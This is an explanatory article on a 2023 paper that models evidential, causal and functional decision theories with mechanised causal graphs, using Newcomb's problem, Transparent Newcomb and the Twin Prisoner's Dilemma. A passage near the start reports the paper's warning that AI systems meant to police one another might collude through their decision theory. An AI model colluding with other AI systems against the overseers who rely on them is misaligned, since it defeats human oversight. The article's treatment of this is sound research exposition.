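# Characterising decision theories with mechanised causal graphs

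## Newcomb's problem and the graphs used to model it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. In most versions, the agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility it can expect. An agent's choice can also be evidence about what sort of agent it is, and so about others who resemble it or have tried to predict it. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should count that evidence when it compares its options. Evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are rival answers to this question.

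In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), Matt MacDermott (Imperial College London), Tom Everitt (Google DeepMind) and Francesco Belardinelli (Imperial College London) set out to express decision theories in a single graphical language, with each theory as a different operation on the same kind of diagram. They posted the paper as a preprint on 20 July 2023, and it does not seem to have been published in a peer-reviewed venue. The Causal Incentives Working Group, a research collective that includes MacDermott, names a journal or conference beside most of its papers but not beside this one. The ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists four papers by MacDermott, but not this one.

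People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour, but anyone who has an AI system's code or weights can copy or inspect it. *Characterising decision theories with mechanised causal graphs* therefore predicts that AI systems will often face such situations. It argues that designers should know what good decision-making is before they hand decisions over to AI systems. It also warns that AI systems meant to police one another might collude if their decision theory favours cooperation where the overseers had counted on mutual defection.

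### Two boxes and a predictor

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor that was right in 99% of previous cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would one-box.

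| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers argue that people who take only the opaque box almost always find the million in it, while people who take both almost never do. Two-boxers argue that the contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two-boxing and 31% one-boxing.

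Newcomb's problem belongs to a wider class of "Newcomblike" problems, in which an action is evidence about things it does not cause. A graph of such a problem has to distinguish evidence from causal influence, and MacDermott and colleagues build one in three steps.

### From association to causation

Three variables describe the situation: the decision D, the prediction P and the player's utility U. Since the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts one-boxing, P determines what is in the box.

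The simplest model is a Bayesian network. This is a directed acyclic graph (every link is an arrow, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point) together with a probability distribution that fits it. The variables with arrows into V are the parents of V, written Pa(V). The distribution fits the graph if it factorises, meaning that the probability of any complete assignment of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

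Pr(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Pr(V₁ | Pa(V₁)) × … × Pr(Vₙ | Pa(Vₙ))

For Newcomb's problem the authors draw D → P, D → U and P → U, which gives

Pr(D, P, U) = Pr(D) × Pr(P | D) × Pr(U | D, P).

The middle factor, Pr(P | D), encodes the predictor's 99% accuracy. The arrow from D to P represents only a correlation, and an arrow from P to D would work equally well because Pr(D) × Pr(P | D) = Pr(P) × Pr(D | P). Neither direction is causal, since the decision comes too late to affect the prediction, and changing the prediction would not change the decision of a player who cannot see it.

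This network is enough for a spectator. On seeing the player take one box, the spectator conditions on D, which means updating the probabilities given that observation, and becomes 99% confident that the million is there. Conditioning on an effect can change the probabilities of its causes. But the network doesn't determine what the box would contain if somebody from outside forced the player's choice.

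The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework the paper uses, treats that as a different kind of question, one about intervention. He puts association on the first rung of a ladder, intervention on the second, and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) on the third. An intervention do(X = x) sets X to x and overrides whatever normally determines it.

Interventions call for a causal Bayesian network, in which every arrow represents a direct causal influence. The distribution after an intervention is then a truncated product. To set a group of variables **Y** to the values **y**, delete the factors that belong to **Y** and keep the others as they were:

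Pr(**V** | do(**Y** = **y**)) = the product of Pr(V | Pa(V)) over every V that is not in **Y**

The formula holds for assignments that agree with **Y** = **y**, and all other assignments get probability zero. Deleting a variable's factor amounts to cutting the arrows into it. This can change the probabilities of downstream variables, but not those of upstream causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example in which Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines, but the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and 0.12 given that she does not, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency. If an intervention determines whether she eats one, the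 probability is 0.26 either way, because her eating is then no longer evidence about her potassium.

Now suppose that the first graph of Newcomb's problem were causal. The operation do(D = one-box) would delete Pr(D) and leave Pr(P | D) alone, so that forcing a player to take one box would put the million there 99% of the time. That is wrong, since the predictor has already finished its work. Turning the arrow round produces the opposite mistake, in which tampering with the prediction alters the choice. The remaining option is a common cause. The authors add a variable for the player's predisposition to one-box or two-box, call it Pre, with arrows to both D and P, and they remove the arrow between D and P:

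Pr(Pre, D, P, U) = Pr(Pre) × Pr(D | Pre) × Pr(P | Pre) × Pr(U | D, P)

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose half of all players are predisposed to one-box, everyone acts on their predisposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Conditional on one-boxing, the probability that the box is full is 0.99. Under do(D = one-box) it is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, and under do(D = two-box) it is also 0.5.

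### Adding the mechanisms

Pre works, but it is an ad hoc fix for one problem, and it leaves unclear exactly what the predictor has access to. The third model replaces Pre more systematically, by adding for every variable another variable that represents how the first gets its value. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already used this device for games and agents.

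A mechanised causal Bayesian network is a causal Bayesian network whose variables divide into two sets, the object-level variables **V** and the mechanism-level variables **Ṽ**. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism-level parent, Ṽ, whose value determines the distribution Pr(V | Pa(V)), where Pa(V) includes only V's object-level parents.

The mechanism of a decision, D̃, is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent does on each observation it might make. A policy is the collection of an agent's decision rules. Since every problem in the paper has only one decision, the paper uses the two terms more or less interchangeably. It also follows the usual convention that rules are deterministic. An agent that randomises can be modelled as one that observes a random signal and acts on it.

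With mechanisms in place, the graph of Newcomb's problem has these arrows:

D̃ → D, D̃ → P̃, P̃ → P, D → U, P → U

There is a utility mechanism Ũ as well, with an arrow to U, but it plays no part in the analysis and the authors leave it out of their diagrams. The corresponding product is

Pr(D̃) × Pr(P̃ | D̃) × Pr(D | D̃) × Pr(P | P̃) × Pr(U | D, P).

In the original problem the player learns nothing useful before choosing, so D̃ has only two possible values, "take one" and "take both", and D takes the same value as D̃. P̃ is how the predictor operates on this player. For example, P̃ could be the probability that the predictor fills the box, which is 0.99 if D̃ = "take one" and 0.01 if D̃ = "take both". The player's character can influence the prediction only through P̃, because the definition allows P just one mechanism parent and so rules out a direct arrow from D̃ to P.

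For Newcomb's problem alone, this graph is only a modest improvement on the previous one, because D̃ plays the same role as Pre and the invented numbers above give the same results. But a decision rule is much more definite than a predisposition, and it stays definite when the player can see something before choosing, as in the Transparent Newcomb problem, where both boxes are see-through. D̃ also gives the modeller a second place to intervene. Setting D changes the player's action on this occasion and leaves the prediction as it was, whereas setting D̃ changes the player's rule and therefore the prediction.

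The arrow from D̃ to P̃ makes a substantive assumption about how the predictor works, which the story of the two boxes does not quite settle. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) has a similar diagram, with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, and explains what would justify it. A predictor that detects effects of the decision theory, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity, could stay accurate even if somebody changed the agent's decision theory from outside, but one that relies only on age, sex and education could not. The second predictor might have an excellent record with ordinary players, but its accuracy would come from background factors that shape both the player's thinking and the forecast. Its graph should therefore have a common cause of D̃ and P̃ and no arrow between them. A player's choice is good evidence about the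 box with either predictor, but changing the player's decision rule would change the box's contents only with the first.

### Backdoor paths

In the mechanised graph D and P are correlated although neither causes the other. A path is the tool for tracing such correlations. It is a chain of linked variables that visits none of them twice, and the arrows along it may point either way. A backdoor path from D is one whose first link is an arrow *into* D. This graph has one backdoor path from D to U:

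D ← D̃ → P̃ → P → U

Read from left to right, the backdoor path follows the spectator's reasoning. The player took one box, so the player's rule is probably to take one box, so the predictor was probably disposed to fill the box, so it probably did, so the player is probably rich. The direct path D → U accounts for the extra $1,000. Conditioning on D lets information flow along both paths. The intervention do(D = d) cuts the link from D̃ to D, which breaks the backdoor path and leaves only the direct one.

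Observing a variable can also block a path, according to the standard rules given by Hammond and colleagues. If a path runs straight through B (A → B → C), or B sends arrows out both ways (A ← B → C), observing B blocks the path. If two arrows meet at B (A → B ← C), the path is blocked until someone observes B or one of its descendants.

Suppose a spectator who wants to forecast the player's winnings has looked inside the opaque box. The spectator then knows P, which blocks the backdoor path because P lies in the middle of P̃ → P → U. If the million is there, learning the player's choice only settles whether the forecast is $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. The spectator may still learn much about the player's character from the choice, but nothing more about the box. Knowing D̃ or P̃ would also block the path.

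By the back-door criterion, if a set of variables blocks every backdoor path from X to Y and contains no descendant of X, then conditioning on X and intervening on X give the same probabilities for Y, given those variables. P meets both requirements, so Pr(U | D, P) = Pr(U | do(D), P). Conditioning and intervening therefore differ in Newcomb's problem only because the box is opaque.

The collider rule is less intuitive. U is an example of a collider, since D and P both point to it. If a player decides by a coin toss that no predictor could foresee, choice and prediction are independent. Now suppose a spectator learns that this player went home with some money. If the spectator then hears that the player took only the opaque box, the box must have been full. Learning about the payoff has made choice and prediction dependent.

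### A probability for the player's own choice

MacDermott and colleagues draw decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and everything else as circles. The shapes come from influence diagrams, a long-established way of drawing decision problems, and a reader who knows those could easily misread the graphs. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph with structure, decision and utility nodes, in which the arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when making it. The decision has no probability distribution until somebody chooses a policy. Hammond and colleagues observe that influence diagrams of this kind in effect treat decisions as causal interventions.

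Leaving D blank is convenient for finding the best policy, but here it would prejudge the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists. There would be no probability of one-boxing, so an evidential reasoner would have nothing to condition on until a policy was in place. MacDermott and colleagues instead give D a distribution like every other variable. The player, or someone modelling the player, has a degree of belief about what the player will do, and that belief is connected to beliefs about the predictor. MacDermott and colleagues think the dispute is about how this distribution should enter the calculation of expected utility.

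One response is that a deliberating agent should not see its own choice this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Cheryl knows she is intervening when she eats the banana, she will not believe that the arrow from potassium deficiency to banana applies to her. Without that arrow, conditioning and intervening agree, and so do EDT and CDT. The encyclopedia suggests that the philosopher Huw Price's 1986 defence of EDT might be reconstructed along these lines. In Newcomb's problem, the player would likewise remove D̃ → D while deliberating. MacDermott and colleagues keep the arrow in the model, and whether it is cut depends on the decision theory.

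## Three ways to calculate expected utility: evidential, causal and functional

EDT, CDT and FDT agents all maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. With E for expected value and Obs for whatever the agent has observed before choosing, MacDermott and colleagues score each option as follows:

EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

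FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Here d is an action and d̃ is a decision rule. An EDT agent asks what it would expect if it learned that it had taken action d. A CDT agent asks what would follow if an outside intervention set its action to d, and an FDT agent asks what would follow if one set its decision rule to d̃. The FDT formula leaves out the observations, but this makes no difference in Newcomb's problem or in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma below, where the agent sees nothing useful before it chooses. The formula also refers to a logical-causal model, in which changing a program's output changes the output of every copy of the program, and this matters in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Newcomb's problem.

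### Newcomb's problem in numbers

An EDT player conditions on D, which leaves both the direct path and the backdoor path to U open. The choice then counts as evidence about the box, and the player compares these two figures:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If it is right with probability R whichever choice the player makes, one-boxing does better whenever R exceeds 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this to describe versions of the experiment that could be run with today's technology.

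A CDT player intervenes on D, so only the direct path stays open. Let p be the player's probability that the opaque box is full. It is the same under both interventions, so the comparison is:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is. The same calculation applies to Transparent Newcomb, where the player can see whether p is 0 or 1. In their discussion of CDT, MacDermott and colleagues write that one should one-box there, but this is a slip, because their formula and their table of what each theory recommends both give two-boxing.

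The FDT player intervenes on D̃. No arrow points into D̃ in this graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the effects run along D̃ → D → U and D̃ → P̃ → P → U. Setting the rule to "take one" gives a 99% chance of a full box and an expected $990,000, while "take both" gives an expected $11,000. The EDT player gets the same figures, because D always matches D̃ and D̃ has no causes in the graph. But the FDT player treats the box's contents as an effect of the rule, while the EDT player treats the action as a sign of the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) do the same calculations in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that introduced FDT under that name, and get the same results, apart from a misprint that gives the EDT one-boxer $999,000.

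EDT and FDT recommend different actions when an action is correlated with something that does not depend on the agent's decision rule. For example, an EDT agent in Cheryl's position who took the correlation between bananas and migraines at face value would avoid bananas. An FDT agent would ignore the correlation, as a CDT agent would, because Cheryl's potassium level does not depend on her decision rule.

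Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent is almost sure that it will take the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence of a cosmic ray and so of a net loss of $900. An EDT agent with that belief takes the $1, which makes the belief true. This problem arises because the agent assigns a probability to its own choice and then conditions on that choice. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT calculation requires only that the player give both choices nonzero probability.

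The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT is that EDT and FDT agents almost always leave Newcomb's problem as millionaires, while CDT agents almost never do. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reason. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* makes the argument more precise by considering a policymaker who can impose one theory on everyone. With these prizes, imposing EDT rather than CDT raises average winnings if it increases the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the predictor does not respond to the change, CDT does better.

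Neal defends two-boxing in the realistic versions but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that such a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts, so the player could not tell whether they were the real player or the simulated one. A simulated player's choice does cause the prediction, so CDT also recommends one-boxing in that case.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

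In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. You can see that your opponent has exactly your source code. You know that the code will compile into the same policy for both of you, but the only way to find out what the policy does is to decide. MacDermott and colleagues only rank the outcomes, but the following illustrative payoffs to you fit their ranking:

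| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

If you follow EDT, your cooperation is conclusive evidence that your twin cooperates too, so you compare 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperate. You would also cooperate with an opponent who makes the same choice as you 80% of the time, because the expected utility is 2.4 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected utility if your choices match more than about 71% of the time.

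If you follow CDT, you hold fixed some probability p that your twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is larger for every p. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, do the same calculation with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and get 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. They object that the CDT agent is counting on something impossible, since one of two identical deterministic programs cannot defect while the other cooperates.

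In Newcomb's problem, moving the intervention from the action to the rule was enough to turn two-boxing into one-boxing. With the twins it may not be enough. Let T be your twin's choice and T̃ your twin's policy, and let S be the source code. In the physical graph, S is a common cause of the two policies:

S → D̃ → D → U and S → T̃ → T → U

The operation do(D̃ = cooperate) cuts the arrow from S to D̃. Your twin's policy still comes from S and does not change, so you again compare 3p with 4p + 1, and you defect.

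In the logical graph, an arrow runs from your policy to your twin's:

D̃ → D → U and D̃ → T̃ → T → U

Now do(D̃ = cooperate) makes both of you cooperate, which gives you a utility of 3, and do(D̃ = defect) makes both of you defect, which gives you 1. So you cooperate.

The two graphs correspond to different meanings of "changing your policy". MacDermott and colleagues say that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. This is usually obvious for a prediction or a box of money, but not for a policy. A physical intervention alters the result of compiling your copy of the code and leaves the other copy alone, while a logical one makes the code compile differently everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Tampering with one display wouldn't affect the other, but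 both would change if the sum were something other than 7336.

The direction of the logical arrow depends on whose decision is under study. Your twin would draw it from T̃ to D̃. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the two policies could cause each other in the model, but they model the world from one agent's point of view.

On the physical graph, the agent's choice also depends on timing. Changing the source code before it is copied is an intervention on S, so it affects both policies. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly find that a CDT agent about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate. Once the copy exists, the same agent with the same preferences sees no reason to do so, because it now regards its own program and its twin's as causally separate. Soares and Fallenstein take this as evidence that CDT is a poor guide even by its own standards. Neal does not accept the cooperative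 conclusion and holds that a rational player in a Prisoner's Dilemma defects under the usual assumptions.

### What each agent would have to know

An EDT agent needs the least information. It can watch similar agents face the same problem, record what they saw, did and received, and estimate the probability of U given D and Obs. This probability describes an association, which is on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. The records must include both choices, because if every agent one-boxes, they provide no evidence about what two-boxers receive.

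A CDT agent needs to know the effects of interventions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it could in principle learn them from a randomised trial, by recruiting similar agents, assigning each an action at random and recording the payoffs. The experimenter must be outside the system so that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. Otherwise, the predictor would fill the boxes to match them, and one-boxing would seem to cause the million.

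Both methods use frequencies among similar agents to set an individual agent's expectations. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* criticises MacDermott and colleagues for not formally separating an agent's subjective expectations from the objective ones. The distinction matters when comparing how well the theories perform, because an agent with a false model can do badly even if it follows a good theory.

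An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if its decision function behaved differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn this from observation and experiment. In the twins example, if an experimenter reprograms one twin, the other carries on as before, as in the physical graph. If the experimenter reprograms both, the result matches the logical graph, but only because the experimenter decided beforehand that the two machines count as running the same function.

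That decision is easy for exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe how it gets harder when an opponent's program is obfuscated or written in another programming language. Other opponents may copy the agent's move only 80% of the time, or rely on a rough model of how the agent thinks. A logical graph would have to represent all these dependencies correctly.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

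Yudkowsky and Soares met the same problem when they defined FDT. Their agent considers what would happen if its decision function gave a certain output, given its beliefs and current observation. But a function's output is a mathematical fact. If the function returns "cooperate" for some input, it could not have returned "defect" for that input, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equalled 3159. The agent therefore has to reason from an impossible premise, and philosophers call this counterpossible reasoning.

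Yudkowsky and Soares first write their formula with an operator that would revise all the agent's beliefs to fit such a premise, but admit that it is not clear how to define one. Their final formula applies Pearl's do-operator to an assumed graph of logical dependencies. They say that discovering such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that he knows of no good model of supposing a mathematical falsehood. When mathematicians do it, they are usually looking for a contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. Anything follows from such a falsehood, so if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

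An agent might try to avoid this by holding on to elementary arithmetic and refusing to draw the absurd conclusions. Schwarz argues that its probabilities would then be incoherent, because arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. A theorem of Joyce's derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it covers FDT as well as CDT, but Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities. He also asks whether a function that gave a different output in one problem would still give the same outputs in all the others. If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

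Schwarz asks why the agent does not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is at worst false, not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. The agent would also have to imagine the predictor's model changing to match, which brings back the impossible premise. The same difficulty arises with the twins, because supposing that *you* are a different kind of agent does not change your twin.

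MacDermott and colleagues' definition avoids the problem in Newcomb's case if the predictor responds to changes in the player's rule, because the arrow from D̃ to P̃ is then an ordinary causal arrow. It does not avoid the problem in the twins' case, because with a given compiler, it is as impossible for your source code to compile into some other policy as it is for the addition to have a different answer.

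Schwarz thinks FDT would give bad advice even with the formal gap filled. Suppose having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. Suppose also that your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. On an FDT agent's logical graph, his choice depends on the same function as yours, so FDT recommends having children to make your own existence more likely, even though you already exist. A CDT agent would not have children and would be happier. One commenter objected that if every generation copies the last exactly, the story needs an endless line of ancestors and is inconsistent. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect dependence in mind.

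Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is superior in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally, and Schwarz sees no neutral definition on which FDT always does best.

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that the formal gap is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if its own output did. People already answer such questions fairly well, which shows that useful heuristics exist. But the mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may be nearly certain of its own output and still have to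 imagine a different one.

Before the FDT paper, Soares and Fallenstein had tried to formulate a version of a closely related theory without a graph. Their agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it searches for a proof in formal arithmetic that some policy leads to that payoff, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the twins' case, it would find no proof that either policy leads to 5. It would then find a proof that "cooperate" leads to 3, because both players run the same program, so it would cooperate.

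This method needs an idealised machine that can tell whether a proof exists, and it only works where outcomes are provable rather than merely probable. It can also misjudge very simple programs. For example, a program might always output "Low" for a payoff of 1, when "Med" would give 2 and "High" would give 3. The proof searcher can prove that the program never outputs "Med", and therefore that if it did, the payoff would be 3. It may then conclude that "Med" is the best policy. This is the failure described by Schwarz's complaint that everything follows from a falsehood. An agent that applies the method to itself avoids this failure, because a proof that it would not choose some policy could lead it to choose that policy.

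The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* proposes a way to construct the logical graph from an agent's uncertainty about logical facts. The agent starts with an intuitive guess about which facts cause which, and revises it until its probabilities show the independencies that the graph implies. If the agent already knows the facts, it can return to an earlier state of belief, or examine how much structure their shortest proofs share.

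The post acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same probabilities, but its author expects that some further independence will usually settle the direction of an arrow in a rich enough graph. The twins alone provide no such independence, because the agreement between their policies is consistent with an arrow from D̃ to T̃, an arrow from T̃ to D̃ or a common cause. Only the first of these graphs makes an FDT agent cooperate.

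*Operationalizing FDT* also defines a logical do-operator. In a logical graph, unlike a physical one, an agent can already have observed something downstream of its action. For example, a player who sees a million dollars in a transparent box has already observed a consequence of their own decision function. The agent therefore has to forget such observations before it cuts the arrows into the decision node and conditions on the new value.

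Yudkowsky and Soares treat observations differently from MacDermott and colleagues. They use separate variables for the output on seeing a full box and the output on seeing an empty box, and the agent intervenes on the one that matches what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues have the agent choose a whole rule, with an action for every possible observation, and explain in a footnote that they do so for simplicity. The definitions agree on Newcomb's problem and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where a rule consists of a single output. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole rule, though as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

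## Choosing a rule without updating on what you see

In Transparent Newcomb, with its two see-through boxes, it matters that the FDT formula leaves out the agent's observations. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. You can follow any of four rules, and with a predictor that is right 99% of the time they are worth:

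| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

Observing the box blocks the backdoor path, so EDT and CDT agents two-box whatever they see, and their expected payoff is $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues report the same total, but the calculation in their footnote comes to $10,990 because it gives a two-boxer who finds a full box $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000.

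### Predicting a response, not an action

In some other versions of the problem, the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that you will one-box, with no mention of what you see. Suppose your rule is to one-box only if the box is empty. If the predictor expects you to one-box, it fills the box, and you two-box. If it expects you to two-box, it leaves the box empty, and you one-box. Both forecasts are wrong, so nobody could predict your action with 99% accuracy, and the problem's description contradicts itself.

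In a graph, the contradiction appears as a cycle. You see the result of the prediction before you act, which requires an arrow from P to D. If the prediction also depends on your action, there must be an arrow from D to P. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the contradiction does not depend on reading the arrows causally. If an agent follows this rule, even the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of one-boxing cases and empty in 99% of two-boxing cases is false.

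The philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with the problem by banning such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead require every accurate prediction to depend on the decision rule rather than on the decision. The graph of Transparent Newcomb is then the mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem with an added arrow, P → D, and has no cycle. The modeller can combine any probabilities for the prediction given the rule with any probabilities for the action given the rule and the prediction.

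A forecast of what you would do on seeing a full box covers one part of your rule. If you one-box only when the box is empty, the predictor can correctly foresee that you would take both boxes on seeing a full one. It therefore usually leaves the box empty, and you take only that box and get nothing. The rule does badly, with an expected payoff of $10,010, but it no longer falsifies the prediction.

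### The precommitment argument

Before the prediction, an EDT or CDT agent would want to commit to one-boxing if it sees a full box, while staying free to take the $1,000 if the box is empty. This would raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. But the predictor responds to what the agent would do, whether or not a commitment binds it. So an agent that follows the rule it would have wanted to commit to does equally well without committing.

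Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers the agent a lift, but only if the agent will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. EDT and CDT agents would see no reason to pay once they arrived, so the driver leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is inconsistent to pay the driver but take both boxes, because the two problems have the same structure.

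Whether a CDT agent would want to commit itself depends on the timing. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. At any time after birth, CDT still recommends two-boxing, because a commitment can no longer affect the prediction.

Putting the argument into a formula takes two changes. The agent has to evaluate decision rules (D̃) instead of actions (D), and it has to stop conditioning on its observations. If it only switches to rules, it calculates

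E[U | do(D̃ = d̃), P = full].

The box is then full in every case the agent considers, so what a rule prescribes for an empty box is irrelevant. Rules that one-box on a full box yield $1,000,000 and rules that two-box yield $1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes, as before. A causal agent that merely ignores the observation does no better, because do(D = d) does not change the probability that the box is full, and two-boxing still adds $1,000.

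With both changes, the agent compares the four totals in the table and picks the rule worth $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues call this "updatelessness" rather than the common name "policy selection", because selecting a policy while conditioning on observations does not have the desired effect.

### The case for updating

An agent that sees the million in the box and takes only that box gives up a sure $1,000, because nothing it does now will remove the million. An updateful agent can agree that being a predictable one-boxer is profitable and still see no reason to take only one box once it has seen the million.

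The sacrifice can be much larger than $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. An FDT agent who receives the demand because of such an error still refuses and loses $1,000,000.

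Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for choosing this way is that such agents do better on average. They add that a rational agent should never expect information to harm it, whereas an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in Transparent Newcomb. They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

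Schwarz answers the argument from average winnings with "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon fills the opaque box if and only if you would two-box in the *original* Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers do better in this version, and nobody knows which of the two problems they are more likely to face. The case is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because it rewards behaviour in a different problem.

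Both sides can accept the arithmetic in the table. They disagree about whether a rule's value before the observation is a reason to follow the rule afterwards. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that the dispute has lasted so long because the two sides are working on different questions.

An updateless agent also needs prior beliefs to start from. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Abram Demski asks which prior beliefs the agent should use and how much information it should ignore. In the graph of Transparent Newcomb, the agent by stipulation ignores what it sees in the boxes and keeps everything else it knows. Demski doubts that realistic agents have a single prior to return to.

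Cooper and colleagues try to get similar results from CDT by developing an idea Neal also uses, that the player may be the predictor's simulation. If a player in the ordinary Newcomb's problem thinks this 50% likely, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Cooper and colleagues prove that, if the behaviour of predictors and copies varies smoothly with the agent's policy, CDT with suitable beliefs of this kind permits every policy that is optimal in advance. CDT may permit other policies too, so it does not necessarily recommend the optimal ones. Their basic setting also does not allow the policy to depend on what the agent sees, which Transparent Newcomb requires.

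### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. A theory is evidential if it conditions, causal if it intervenes in an ordinary causal model, and functional if it intervenes in a logical-causal model. It is updateful if it selects D and conditions on the observations, and updateless if it selects D̃ and does not. This gives six theories:

| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
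|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U ∣ D, Obs] | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U ∣ do(D), Obs], causal model | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ do(D), Obs], logical-causal model | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ D̃] | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ do(D̃)], causal model | one-box | one-box | defect |
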